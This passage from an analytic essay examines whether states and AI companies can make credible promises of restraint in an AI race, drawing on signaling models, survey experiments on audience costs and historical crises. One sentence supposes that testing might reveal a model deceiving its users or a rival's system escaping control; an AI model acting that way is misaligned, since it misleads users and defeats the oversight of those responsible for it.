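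This is a pooling equilibrium. The rival learns nothing about which type of state it faces, but it doesn't need to know, because the penalty would hold back even an aggressive one.

In the basic model, no promise would be made only by restrained states and so let the rival tell them from aggressive ones, however large the penalty for breaking it. Suppose only restrained states promised and the rival attacked all the others. An aggressive state that stayed silent would get −2. If it promised, it would avoid the attack and get at least 0, since it could always keep its word, so it would promise too.

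Patell and Guest find one special case in which a promise distinguishes the two types of state. An aggressive state may fear that, if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will build powerful AI of its own and erase the lead. If this fear makes holding back worth −3 to an aggressive state instead of 0, and the penalty for breaking the promise is 13, an aggressive state that promised would get −3 whether it kept its word or broke it. It would therefore rather stay silent and fight now, for −2. In general, holding back must be worth −*c* or less to an aggressive state, and the penalty must be at least V_D plus *c*, which is 12 here. The rival can then trust any state that promises, but it attacks any state that doesn't. The result is war with every aggressive state, which the uninformative promise avoids by keeping the peace with both types.

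A penalty below V_D has no effect in this model. With *m* at 6, an aggressive state that promises, waits and then breaks the promise still gains 4. The rival knows this and ignores the promise. It waits only if it already thought the chance of facing an aggressive state was at most 25 percent, and in that case it would have waited without a promise. Real governments vary more than the model's two types, and a penalty of 6 would hold back those that value domination at 5, so partial penalties are probably worth more in practice than the model implies.

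### Why paying in advance does not help

A government might try to prove its good intentions through a sunk cost, such as giving up something valuable at once. This fails completely in Patell and Guest's model. A restrained state will give up at most 2, because all it gains is avoiding the attack. An aggressive state will give up as much as 12, because being believed saves it from the attack and also lets it dominate later. It would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained state would, and more readily. The sacrifice also doesn't make domination less attractive afterward.

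In Slantchev's example, mobilizing showed that a challenger was tough because only a tough challenger could bear the burden of doing it. A promise of restraint is different, because those who don't intend to keep it gain the most from being believed.

Costs that come due later regardless of the state's conduct fail for the same reason. If the state can recover its payment by keeping its word, as with assets in escrow, the cost again depends on its conduct, and the required amount is again V_D. Patell and Guest allow that sunk costs can help in one way, since voters may dislike a leader more for breaking a promise after spending heavily on it than for simply breaking it.

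### Building trust through smaller tests

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. He finds that, in general, costly signals can reassure if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Sunk costs fail to reassure in Patell and Guest's model because it reverses this condition.

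Kydd's remedy is to start with a smaller issue. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains his model with simple payoffs. Two players each choose whether to cooperate, first on the smaller issue and then on a larger one. In the second round, a benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other's cooperation, while a hostile player gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. Either type gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. The first round has the same payoffs, scaled up or down.

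A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up a chance to exploit the other now for a better chance later. If the first round is worth little, hostile players cooperate to deceive. If it is worth too much, even benign players are afraid to cooperate. In between, only benign players cooperate, and they can then recognize each other. When each player thinks there is one chance in three that the other is benign, this happens if the first round is worth between two thirds of the second round's value and twice that value. When the chance is one in ten, the range is 20 to 25 percent of the second round's value. The range never disappears, which is why Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other, however great their initial mistrust.

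In an AI race, the stakes of the second round could be so large that good behavior in the first reveals little. If a decisive strategic advantage is worth a hundred times more than anything at stake beforehand, a hostile state would find it worthwhile to cooperate in early tests unless others already gave it almost no chance of being benign. An early test is informative only if cooperating requires a hostile state to give up something close in value to what it hopes to win later. Halting a training run that would have given a real lead might come near this. Keeping a promise to build slowly could therefore help make a promise not to dominate believable, which a speech about peaceful intentions could not do.

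Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The researchers told each player whether he or she was benign or hostile, and how likely the other player was to be benign. They varied the value of the first round from a fifth to twice that of the second. As Kydd's model predicts, cooperation in the first round was a stronger sign that a player was benign when that round was worth more. When it was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little about a player's type. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85 percent. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

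But the students cooperated much less than the model predicts. When the chance of a benign partner was only one in three, pairs of benign players still ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time at intermediate stakes. Initial mistrust also had a considerable effect, although under the model it should have had none. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for heads of government, but the researchers deliberately chose conditions that favored cooperation, and there is no obvious reason why leaders who suspect each other of seeking domination would be more trusting.

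Glaser (1994), in *Realists as Optimists*, argued that military restraint can itself show benign motives. A state can cut its forces, pass up easy conquests or buy mainly defensive weapons. An aggressive state loses more by doing any of these, because it wanted to use what it gave up. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, replies that benign states lose something too. A state that disarms to reassure one rival is weaker against all the others, so honest states may send only weak signals, which dishonest ones can easily copy.

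Buying defensive weapons also reveals little about a country's intentions if observers can't tell them from offensive ones. This is especially difficult with AI, since a system that designs medicines may also help design weapons. Keeping a promise to build slowly has the same drawback as disarming. A company that keeps it gives up revenue, and a government gives up military and economic strength, including relative to countries that promised nothing.

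In Patell and Guest's model, both types of state willingly accept enormous penalties for breaking promises of restraint. A restrained state in the model loses nothing by promising, because it never wanted to do what it gives up. A real promise may restrict a state's dealings with third countries or expose it to punishment on a false accusation, which helps explain why governments do not accept such penalties as readily. Yoder adds that hawkish voters may not object to a breach, and estimates of the penalty's size from survey experiments differ.

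Yoder also points out that an observer often cannot tell which goal lies behind an action. A state that threatens war over a disputed island has good reason to say plainly that it wants the island, but a state trying to reassure others has reason to attribute anything alarming it does to a harmless motive. A government that promised restraint and then doubled its computing capacity could say, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted faster economic growth.

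### Penalties that shrink and leaders who change

Patell and Guest name two problems that a decisive advantage makes worse. In the first, the power shift problem, a penalty that looks large today may look small to a state that has become far richer and stronger. Suppose the leading state promises restraint when domination is worth 10 and the penalty is 12. If powerful AI later raises the value of domination to 30, or makes foreign retaliation so weak that the penalty falls to 4, the state will break its word. The rival can foresee this and will discount the promise from the start.

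Foreign audiences are especially likely to lose their power to punish a broken promise. Governments usually keep their promises to each other because they will have to deal with each other again, but a state that can dictate terms needs no future favors. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country that dominated the world by force would lose the goodwill it could have had by growing rich peacefully. But they doubt that this is enough to make a promise credible by itself.

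Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, found the same tension in a survey experiment that did not involve AI. They asked Americans how the United States should respond to demands from China in a hypothetical dispute, and varied China's power and past behavior. When China was more powerful, its threats were more believable and its promises of restraint less so. A record of restraint made the promises more believable. So a lead that makes an American declaration about winning the AI race more believable would tend to make an American promise not to abuse the victory less believable.

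The other difficulty is the type shift problem. In a signaling model, a state's type, meaning its true preferences, is normally fixed. But officials leave, successors want different things, and gaining great power may change what people want. Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained state turns aggressive with probability *p* before its advantage arrives. A rival that is sure the leading state is restrained today still loses 8*p* on average by waiting, compared with 2 by attacking, so it waits only if *p* is at most *c*/V_B, which is 25 percent here.

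The calculation matters only if the changed state would break its promise. A penalty of 10 would hold back a new leader who values domination at 10 as firmly as the old one, but not a leader who values it at 15. A leader who takes over after the penalty has shrunk would not be held back either, so the two problems reinforce each other.

Libya is an example of the rival's worry. Before dismantling his nuclear program in 2003, Muammar al-Gadhafi repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, and he received them. In 2011, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against his government. Cebul and colleagues say that the United States arguably broke its word. A government deciding whether to trust an American promise about AI would have to consider whether future presidents would keep it.

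The more a war would hurt the rival, the higher the chance of a change it will tolerate. If attacking lowered the rival's payoff by 6 instead of 2, it would wait even when the chance of a change was 75 percent. Nuclear powers might therefore tolerate a lot of doubt about each other, although Patell and Guest warn that a government that fears for its survival may accept the risk of nuclear war.

Yoder treats power shifts as central to the general problem of reassurance. A rising state with hostile aims has good reason to cooperate while it is weak and wait until it is stronger. Threats do not have this problem, because a state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing when it is stronger. Yoder's earlier model in *Hedging for Better Bets* offers a partial remedy. If the declining state adopts limited containment, short of war, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to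 be friendly, so friendly behavior becomes better evidence of friendly aims. Schram and Yoder similarly find in *Putting Yourself Out There* that limited conflict can help adversaries make credible assurances and avoid a larger conflict. In an AI race, the leader's promises might be easier to believe if a government kept building its own systems and defenses while it negotiated with the leader.

### How much reassurance a rival needs

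Patell and Guest's main reply to these difficulties is that their model describes the worst case, in which the rival is certain that the leading state will gain a decisive advantage. Real governments can doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to use that advantage against them. So a promise only has to lower the rival's fear below the point at which it would attack. Kydd and McManus likewise find, in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, that assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them, as it may when power is shifting.

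Using the earlier numbers, suppose a rival sees a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 70 percent chance that it would then use it. The overall chance of domination is about 34 percent, so the rival loses 2.7 on average by waiting and 2 by attacking, and it attacks. If a promise lowers only the last estimate, from 70 to 50 percent, the average loss from waiting falls to just under 2 and the rival holds off. The rival doesn't have to think the promise is certain, or even likely, to hold. The promise may not have to last forever either, since the rival may expect to catch up in a few years.

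A declaration of ambition can undo this effect. A rival that hears the White House describe the prize of the race as global dominance may well raise its estimate of the chance that America would use a decisive lead against it. In this example, a rise from 50 back to 70 percent is enough to make attacking the rival's better choice again. The rival may also tolerate less doubt about the promise as AI improves. If it put the first two chances at 90 percent each, it would hold off only if it thought the chance of America using its advantage was below about 31 percent. A promise that was enough to prevent an attack in the early years of the race could then become insufficient, even if no one had broken it.

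## Survey experiments on broken threats and broken promises

In the models, the modeler chooses the size of the penalty for breaking a commitment. Political scientists have tried to measure the real penalty by asking members of the public to judge a hypothetical leader who says one thing and does another. Most of the scenarios are about war, so the results are a better guide to how a penalty might work in an AI race than to how large it would be.

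### The standard experiment

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, set the pattern by giving Americans in opinion surveys a vignette, a short invented story, in which a foreign country invades its neighbor. One random group read that the president said the United States would stay out, and that it did. Another group read that the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, then did nothing when it continued. Tomz asked everyone whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation.

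Both versions end with the invasion continuing and no American troops fighting. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in their politics and their feelings about war. If fewer people approve in the group that read about the threat, the threat and the retreat from it must be the reason. The gap between the two approval ratings is the audience cost, which Tomz measured at 16 percentage points.

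The penalty for backing down is hard to measure in real crises because leaders who expect a heavy one avoid making threats they may have to abandon. The heaviest penalties therefore rarely appear in the historical record. Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researcher writes the scenario and can have the president back down however heavy the penalty would be.

Tomz found a penalty under a wide range of conditions. It grew as the president escalated further before giving up, for instance by displaying military force, and it was especially clear among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy. Of the people who disapproved, 72 percent said it was because the president had said one thing and done another. The figure drops to 61 percent without those who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most worried about the country's reputation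 for resolve, and only a minority objected to the dishonesty itself.

The effect also appears outside the United States. Davies and Johns (2013), in *Audience Costs Among the British Public*, found it in a survey of 2,235 people in Britain, although its size varied with the circumstances. Takei, Moon and Imada note in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) that experiments in China and Russia suggest audience costs exist there too. The Chinese experiments are relevant to China's declarations about AI, but a survey can only show that citizens would disapprove, and in a dictatorship their disapproval may have no consequences.

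Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out a gap in Tomz's design. Tomz compared a president who backs down with one who never made a threat. But a president who has already made a threat must choose between backing down and going to war, and war may be unpopular too. Trager and Vavreck therefore measured approval at every possible end of a crisis, including war. Similarly, a company or government that has already made a declaration about AI has to compare the reaction to slowing down with the reaction to carrying on.

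### Backing out and backing in

Levy, McKoy and colleagues extended the experiment to promises of restraint in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). They reasoned that people who dislike inconsistency would also punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Abraham Lincoln similarly promised not to invade the South in 1861 and then ordered an attack in Virginia.

They recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and used almost the same story as Tomz. The table shows the six versions of the story and the share of respondents who approved of the president's conduct in each. The last column gives the closest equivalent in an AI race.

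| The president said | The president then | Respondents | Approval | Equivalent in an AI race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We will stay out | Stayed out | 369 | 51% | Promising restraint and keeping to it |
| We will stay out | Sent troops | 372 | 41% | Promising restraint and racing |
| We will stay out | Sent troops because of new information | 370 | 51% | Promising restraint and racing, with an excuse |
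| We will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 365 | 53% | Declaring an ambition and pursuing it |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Did nothing | 372 | 29% | Declaring an ambition and slowing down |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Did nothing because of new information | 378 | 65% | Declaring an ambition and slowing down, with an excuse |

Levy and colleagues measured the penalty for backing out by comparing the two presidents who kept troops at home without citing new information. Approval was 29 percent for the one who had threatened to send troops and 51 percent for the one who had promised to stay out, a gap of 22 points. They measured the penalty for backing in by comparing the two presidents who sent troops. Approval was 53 percent for the one who had threatened to do so and 41 percent for the one who had promised not to, a gap of 12 points.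 The margins of error are wide, putting the penalty between 16 and 30 points for backing out and between 4 and 19 for backing in, but the difference between the two penalties is statistically significant.

The table also shows how much approval a president who has already made a threat or promise would lose by breaking it. After a threat, approval was 53 percent if the president sent troops and 29 percent if the president did nothing, a drop of 24 points. After a promise to stay out, approval fell by only 10 points, from 51 to 41 percent, if the president broke the promise. If the same numbers held for AI, abandoning a declared pursuit of superintelligence would lower a president's approval by more than twice as much as breaking a promise of restraint.

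People forgive a broken promise of restraint more easily than a broken threat partly because it does less harm to their view of the president. Backing out raised the share of respondents who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while backing in raised it by 8. Backing out also made many more people say that the president had hurt the country's reputation, but backing in hardly did. The two had similar effects on only one question. In both cases, the share who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American threats and promises rose by more than 30 points. Respondents seem to have recognized that breaking a promise of restraint makes a country less believable, but they didn't hold it against the president as much.

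Levy and colleagues also suggest that it was easier to hold the president to the threat than to the promise. When making the threat, the president specified the event that would trigger action, and that event then happened. The promise had no stated conditions, so respondents may have taken "we will stay out" to mean "we will stay out for now." If they are right, the wording of an AI pledge could change the penalty for breaking it. Suleyman's pledge to stop work on any system that could run away resembles the threat in that it states a condition. A general promise to develop AI responsibly would be much easier to break without anyone noticing.

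The penalty for backing in is also less certain than that for backing out. Takei and Paolino (2022), in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. They again found a penalty for backing out, but people were no less supportive of a president who backed into a war than of one who had behaved consistently. They conclude that earlier research may have overstated the importance of consistency, or that the penalty depends on time and context. American troops were leaving Afghanistan that summer, which may have affected how people judged a story about intervention, though the direction of any effect is unclear.

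Kai Quek's *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), which used a design similar to that of Levy and colleagues, did find that the public punishes a leader who breaks a commitment to peace. Two of the three experiments therefore found a penalty for backing in, while all the experiments on military threats described so far found a penalty for backing out. Someone designing a promise of restraint for AI should not count on the public to enforce it.

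### The excuse of new information

Two of the groups in the table read that the president had changed course after receiving new information. If the president had made a threat, the information suggested that involvement was not in America's interest. If the president had promised to stay out, it suggested that involvement was in America's interest. Military experts agreed in both cases.

A president who backed out for this reason got 65 percent approval, 36 points more than without the excuse and 14 points more than a president who had stayed out from the start. The penalty for backing in shrank from 12 points to 2, with a margin of error that includes zero. In 2012, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz had tested the same excuse for backing out. Approval in their experiment was 39 percent, compared with 33 percent for a president who never got involved, but a difference that small could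 have been due to chance. The extra approval may therefore be a quirk of one survey, but neither survey found a penalty for backing out when the president had the excuse.

A threat no longer gives the president a reason to fight when information against sending troops provides an excuse not to. Doing nothing with this excuse got 65 percent approval, while sending troops got 53 percent. The true difference is probably larger than 12 points, because the president who sent troops in the story had received no such information. One who sent troops despite it would presumably have been less popular.

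AI development could provide such excuses. A company might find during testing that a new model deceives its users, or a government might learn that a rival's system had escaped control. A leader who then slowed down would resemble the president with 65 percent approval much more than the one with 29 percent. This is a serious problem for the claim that declarations lock speakers into racing. If the public accepts evidence of danger as a reason to change course, a declaration binds only a speaker who wants to slow down without such evidence.

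But a promise of restraint has the same weakness. A government that had promised to build slowly could say that its intelligence services had found a secret Chinese training run. If voters reacted as Levy and colleagues' respondents did, it could then race and lose almost no political support. The promise would fail when the government thought it had a good reason to break it, which is the situation its rivals worry about most.

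But the experiment makes the excuse look stronger than it would be in practice. Respondents read that the information existed and that the experts agreed. A real president would have to persuade people of both, while opponents argued that the information was wrong or convenient. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the two parts of the excuse separately. New intelligence and expert agreement each reduced the penalty on their own, and intelligence reduced it slightly more. So a leader who could point to some new fact might not need every AI researcher to agree. But many such facts would come from inside the companies, and outsiders could not easily check them.

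People may also come up with an excuse themselves. Levy and colleagues asked respondents who had read nothing about new information whether they thought the president had received some. Those who read about backing in were 8 points more likely to think so than those who read about backing out. This might explain some of the difference between the two penalties, but it doesn't explain why people assume that a president who goes to war has learned something and one who decides against it has not. If they think about AI the same way, they may assume that a company that speeds up has its reasons and one that slows down has simply failed.

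In most experiments, the president does nothing after making a threat, but real leaders often retreat only part of the way and do something milder. *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) examines whether substituting a milder action, such as imposing sanctions after threatening force, reduces the penalty. An AI company has many intermediate options. It could keep training a new model but delay the release, or release it to a few customers, and describe either as progress towards its declared goal.

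### Anger at the declaration itself

Tomz's comparison has another ambiguity. The president who backs down has both made a threat and failed to carry it out, while the other president has done neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that people may object to either. They call disapproval of the threat itself a belligerence cost, to distinguish it from the cost of being inconsistent. They ran an experiment that separates the two and concluded that earlier experiments may have exaggerated how much people care about consistency.

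Only the cost of going back on a declaration can tie a leader's hands. Suppose 50 percent of voters approve of a president who says nothing about racing to superintelligence. If the president instead declares that America will win, approval immediately falls to 40 percent, and if the president later slows down, it falls to 35. Tomz's method would compare 50 with 35 and give an audience cost of 15 points. But the president lost 10 of those points by making the declaration and won't get them back by racing, so only the other 5 are a reason not to slow down.

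In the survey by Levy and colleagues, a president who made a threat and carried it out was about as popular as one who publicly promised to stay out and did (53 and 51 percent), so there is no obvious sign that respondents resented the threat. This isn't conclusive, because some may have disliked the threat while others liked the military action that followed. The survey also had no president who kept quiet.

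The tariff experiment in *Trade Rage* gives a clearer case of anger at the threat itself. Respondents read about a president facing a trade deficit with China, Canada or an unnamed country. The president either left tariffs alone, threatened to raise them and backed down, or threatened to raise them and did so. Americans disapproved of the threat and generally supported backing down from it. In that situation, public opinion pushes a leader towards retreat, so the threat doesn't commit the leader to raising tariffs.

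Declarations about AI may be closer to tariff threats than to military ones. They concern economic policy at least as much as war, and their effects on jobs and prices would reach people who never think about foreign affairs. If most voters dislike the race, a president who slowed it down might gain support despite having promised to win. The experiments show only that public opposition could turn the penalty for backing down into a reward. Opinion polls would have to establish whether most voters oppose the race.

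Kertzer and Brutger found that the penalty also depends on who the leader's supporters are. In later research they found that hawks, who favor a forceful foreign policy, worry that inconsistency will damage the country's reputation, while doves worry as much about the damage from belligerence. A president whose supporters want to beat China at all costs would therefore have more to fear from slowing down than one whose supporters never liked the race. But a president with hawkish supporters probably wanted to race in the first place, so declarations may most strongly bind speakers who would have raced without them.

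The effect of a broken commitment may also depend on how strongly people feel about the policy itself. For *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin asked Americans about a leader who restricts trade, and told some of them that this would break an international agreement. People who already had firm views on trade reacted little to the news about the agreement and judged the leader by whether they liked the policy. The broken commitment mattered mainly to people who had no strong opinion on trade.

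In the case of AI, people who fear superintelligence would therefore welcome a slowdown whatever the president had declared, and people who want to beat China would forgive a broken promise of restraint. Making such a promise binding would then depend on people without firm views punishing a leader who broke it. They are also likely to follow the subject least closely, so they may not hear about the broken promise. As AI becomes a bigger political issue and more people form firm opinions, the penalty for inconsistency could shrink, even though far more people would be paying attention.

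Nomikos and Sambanis, in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), argue that the usual vignettes mix up inconsistency with incompetence. A president who drops a threat looks like someone who misjudged the situation, and they attribute the larger part of the measured penalty to this impression. The penalty for looking incompetent can still commit a leader to a threat, because following through avoids it. But a good explanation can remove the penalty, which fits the finding that new information makes backing out acceptable. A company might escape most of this penalty if it announced a slowdown as a deliberate response to a danger it had discovered, but it would not if it slowed down because its models had stopped improving.

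### Trump and partisanship

Many Americans judge a president mainly by party, and Donald Trump has changed position often. One could reasonably expect his supporters to forgive him for backing down and his opponents to condemn him whatever he did. If so, his declaration that America would win the AI race would do little to constrain him.

*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) reports a survey experiment conducted during the 2016 presidential transition. It varied whether the leader who made a threat and backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "the President." Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was "in America's interest." Even Democrats accepted this excuse from Trump, although they doubted his credibility. The excuse was much less substantial than the one in the survey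 by Levy and colleagues, since it included no new facts or experts.

The experiment took place before Trump took office, and respondents may have judged a hypothetical President Trump more evenly than they would judge the real one now. The political scientists Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald reported in the *Washington Post* in 2017 that his supporters did not care about his reversals on Syria. He had opposed American airstrikes there for years before ordering them, which was a case of backing in. The two findings are compatible if voters punish Trump for backing out but not for backing in, but they could equally mean that people are more loyal to a sitting president than to a hypothetical one.

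The experiment by Evers and colleagues may mean that Trump's supporters would punish him for conceding the AI race but forgive him for breaking a promise of restraint, which would be discouraging for a slowdown. The more hopeful reading is that he could make a slowdown acceptable by presenting it as good for America, and that members of both parties would listen.

### How foreigners see the penalty

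In October 2025, Takei and colleagues tested whether foreigners notice the penalty a leader faces at home. This time, their 1,404 American respondents played the foreign audience. In the story, set in 2035, an unnamed Country A objects to an American military base in a neighboring country. Country A's leader either makes no threat or threatens to remove the base by force, and either way then does nothing. The researchers also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship, and asked respondents whether its people would approve of the leader's conduct.

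Respondents expected the empty threat to lower the leader's approval by 28.6 percentage points. The expected drop was 27 points in a democracy and 30 in a dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. Before learning how the story ended, respondents also judged how likely an attack was. The threat raised the share who thought it likely by 22 points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship, which was not a significant difference either. Fearon had expected democracies to have the advantage here. If Americans think about AI in the same way, they would take a public declaration by the Chinese government about as seriously as one by a democracy.

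But respondents may have just imagined how they themselves would feel about such a leader. The threat could also have seemed believable for reasons other than the leader's fear of the public, such as damage to Country A's reputation abroad. In an earlier experiment, Takei found that Americans believed public threats only slightly more than private ones, so most of a threat's effect seems to come from making it at all rather than from making it publicly.

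The respondents were also ordinary citizens, not officials. Takei and colleagues cite some reassuring evidence: an earlier study of how people judge a country's resolve found largely the same results among the American public and members of the Israeli parliament. They also cite Quek's 2016 experiments on sunk costs, in which determined players were more willing to pay to show their resolve, but the players watching them did not change their judgments of who was determined. If governments react like those players, spending billions of dollars on data centers may do less to convince a rival of a company's determination than the company expects.

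Researchers have also measured how breaking commitments damages a country's reputation among foreigners. In an experiment by Cebul and colleagues, learning that China had broken commitments in another dispute lowered Americans' belief in its assurances by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But in that version of the scenario, China had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression.

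Takei isolated the effect of a broken commitment in an experiment with 1,515 American adults in May 2024. Respondents read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup at some point in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment, to a peaceful rise for China or to military restraint for Japan. The buildup was the same in every version, so any difference between the groups came from the broken commitment.

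Mentioning the commitment reduced the share of people who would believe the country's future commitments by 18 percentage points for China and 5 points for Japan, though the drop for Japan fell just short of statistical significance. On a finer four-point scale, belief fell by 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan, both statistically significant drops. Takei attributes the difference to people excusing an ally, whose buildup may even make them safer, and assuming the worst of a rival.

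If Chinese officials judge America as Americans judge China, a broken American promise of restraint would damage trust in the United States most in Beijing, where the promise most needs to be believed. Allied governments might overlook it. The United States therefore has some reason to keep such a promise, if it still expects to need China's trust later.

However, the damage did not clearly spread beyond belief in future commitments. Takei also asked whether respondents supported the change of policy, wanted to work with the government, trusted the government, and trusted its citizens. Across these four questions about each of two countries, only three of the eight results showed a significant drop. China did not suffer more than Japan on any of them. People would still cooperate on matters of common interest with a government whose word they had stopped trusting. A country that broke an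 AI agreement might therefore find it harder to negotiate the next one but lose little of its trade, a smaller penalty than the fall in credibility suggests.

### From presidents at war to AI companies

The experiments show that people can dislike a broken commitment for its own sake, since the researchers compare versions with the same policy. They cannot show how much a leader would give up to avoid that dislike. To convert a 22-point fall in approval into the payoffs of the race example, we would need to know what the president wants and how soon the next election is.

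Respondents also can't miss the breach, because they read about the threat and the retreat within a minute of each other. A company's declaration and its slowdown may be years apart, and most people will have heard of neither, which would make the real penalty smaller than in the surveys. On the other hand, opposition politicians and newspapers might repeat a real president's broken promise every day for a month. The vignettes leave this out, and it could make the real penalty larger.

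A broken promise of restraint is also easier to hide in AI than in war. Troops crossing a border are visible, but a company can break a promise to build slowly just by continuing its existing work, so the public may never find out.

Levy and colleagues left out what happened after the president's decision, so that respondents would judge only the decision. In an AI race, the consequences could matter far more than whether leaders kept their word. If America slowed down and China then announced a much stronger system, voters would blame the president for losing the lead, whether or not there had been a declaration. If a company broke a promise of restraint and its system caused a disaster, hardly anyone would think about the promise.

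The results are even harder to apply to companies, because the respondents were judging governments as members of the public. They had no money at stake, as investors do, and could not resign, as engineers can. A fall in public approval threatens a president's party at the next election, but it does little to a chief executive whose customers keep paying.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would split respondents into six groups, each reading about a company that first declares it will build superintelligence, promises to hold back, or says nothing, and then either slows down or carries on. Comparing reactions to slowing down after a declaration and after silence would separate dislike of the broken declaration from dislike of slowing down itself. Telling some respondents that the company slowed down because of a safety discovery would show whether that excuse works as well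 for companies as it does for presidents.

Takei calculated that an experiment of this kind needs about 392 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, so six groups would require about 2,350 people. It is easy to recruit that many members of the public, but it would be much harder to recruit that many venture capitalists or AI researchers, who have more power over the companies. A smaller survey of them could easily miss a modest penalty.

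## The historical record of public commitments by governments

Political scientists and historians studying real cases have found few leaders who clearly lost votes or power over a broken commitment. They disagree about whether such penalties are rare or just hard to see.

### Why the heaviest penalties go unseen

The historical record can understate how much approval leaders lose by abandoning a public commitment, because leaders who would lose the most avoid doing so. Suppose ten presidents each consider promising to win a technology race. Five would lose 20 points of approval if they later gave up, and the other five would lose 2. The first five either make no promise or keep it, so only presidents in the second group promise and then retreat. A historian who studied these retreats would estimate the penalty at 2 points, although the average for all ten presidents is 11.

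*Looking for Audience Costs* (Schultz 2001) examines this selection problem. Researchers want to know whether leaders who escalate a crisis and then back down risk losing their jobs, and whether democratic leaders run a greater risk than dictators. But they can observe the penalty only if a leader makes a threat, the rival resists and the leader retreats. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* reports that some researchers therefore call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science.

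The record of public commitments also omits crises that governments handled in private. *Going Private* (Baum 2004) argues that American presidents often handle crises out of public view when the stakes are modest, even though a public threat might be more believable.

The companies and governments that have made declarations about AI may likewise be those that expected little trouble if they changed their minds. If one of them backed down without being punished, that would not show that every other company or government could do the same.

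### Crises in which a penalty should have appeared

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, think that the selection argument is overstated. Leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and researchers can study what happens to them. Snyder and Borghard reviewed international crises since 1945 and chose those that should have been easiest for audience cost theory to explain, because a leader had issued a clear ultimatum or seemed committed by his public statements. They then used polls, newspapers and legislative debates to find out whether critics objected to the broken threat or to the policy itself.

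The best evidence for the theory would be a case where the public opposed military action before a leader threatened it, then punished the leader for not carrying out the threat. Snyder and Borghard found no clear example of this. The table lists their four main cases.

| Crisis | Public commitment | What followed | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the canal | Egypt refused; Britain and France attacked, then stopped within days under American financial pressure | Neither government suffered much |
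| Iran hostages, 1979–81 | Jimmy Carter said military action was the only next step he could see if sanctions failed | A rescue mission failed, and Carter took no further military action | Carter's ratings fell, but many people had wanted tougher action before the threat |
| India and China, 1959–62 | Jawaharlal Nehru published his uncompromising letters to China, and India moved troops forward | China attacked and drove the Indian troops back | The public supported a hard line because it saw China as an aggressor |
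| Cuban missiles, 1962 | John F. Kennedy warned of grave consequences if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba | The Soviet Union did so, then withdrew them | Most Americans had wanted tougher action against Cuba before the missiles came to light |

Suez is the clearest test. In September 1956, 49 percent of Britons opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent supported it. When the government attacked anyway, more people thought the attack was wrong than right. After the cease-fire, 53 percent agreed with how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the situation. *The Guardian* remarked that the government had gained credit for stopping a war it had helped to start. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, although some hawks in his party may have encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election.

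Nehru's case shows another way a declaration can bind a leader. He reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he gave up the disputed land. Snyder and Borghard doubt this, because he dominated Indian politics and wanted a hard line himself. They add that the Indian public opposed concessions because Nehru had convinced it that China was the aggressor and that India would win, not because he had staked his credibility. This was therefore not an audience cost in the narrow sense. But a leader who persuades voters that a rival is dangerous and a race is winnable will still find it harder to stop. Such a leader might have to change voters' minds about the race before slowing down, since an excuse for breaking the promise would not be enough.

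The Cuban missile crisis provides some of the best evidence that leaders worry about their own past statements. Kennedy told his advisers he should have said a month earlier that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba, because doing nothing after a public warning would increase the risks. He did not say whether he was thinking of voters or of the Soviet Union. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, called the missiles a domestic political problem, but thought the wording of the warning left the choice of action open: "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" He thought surveillance and a naval blockade might be enough.

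### Vague threats and forgiving publics

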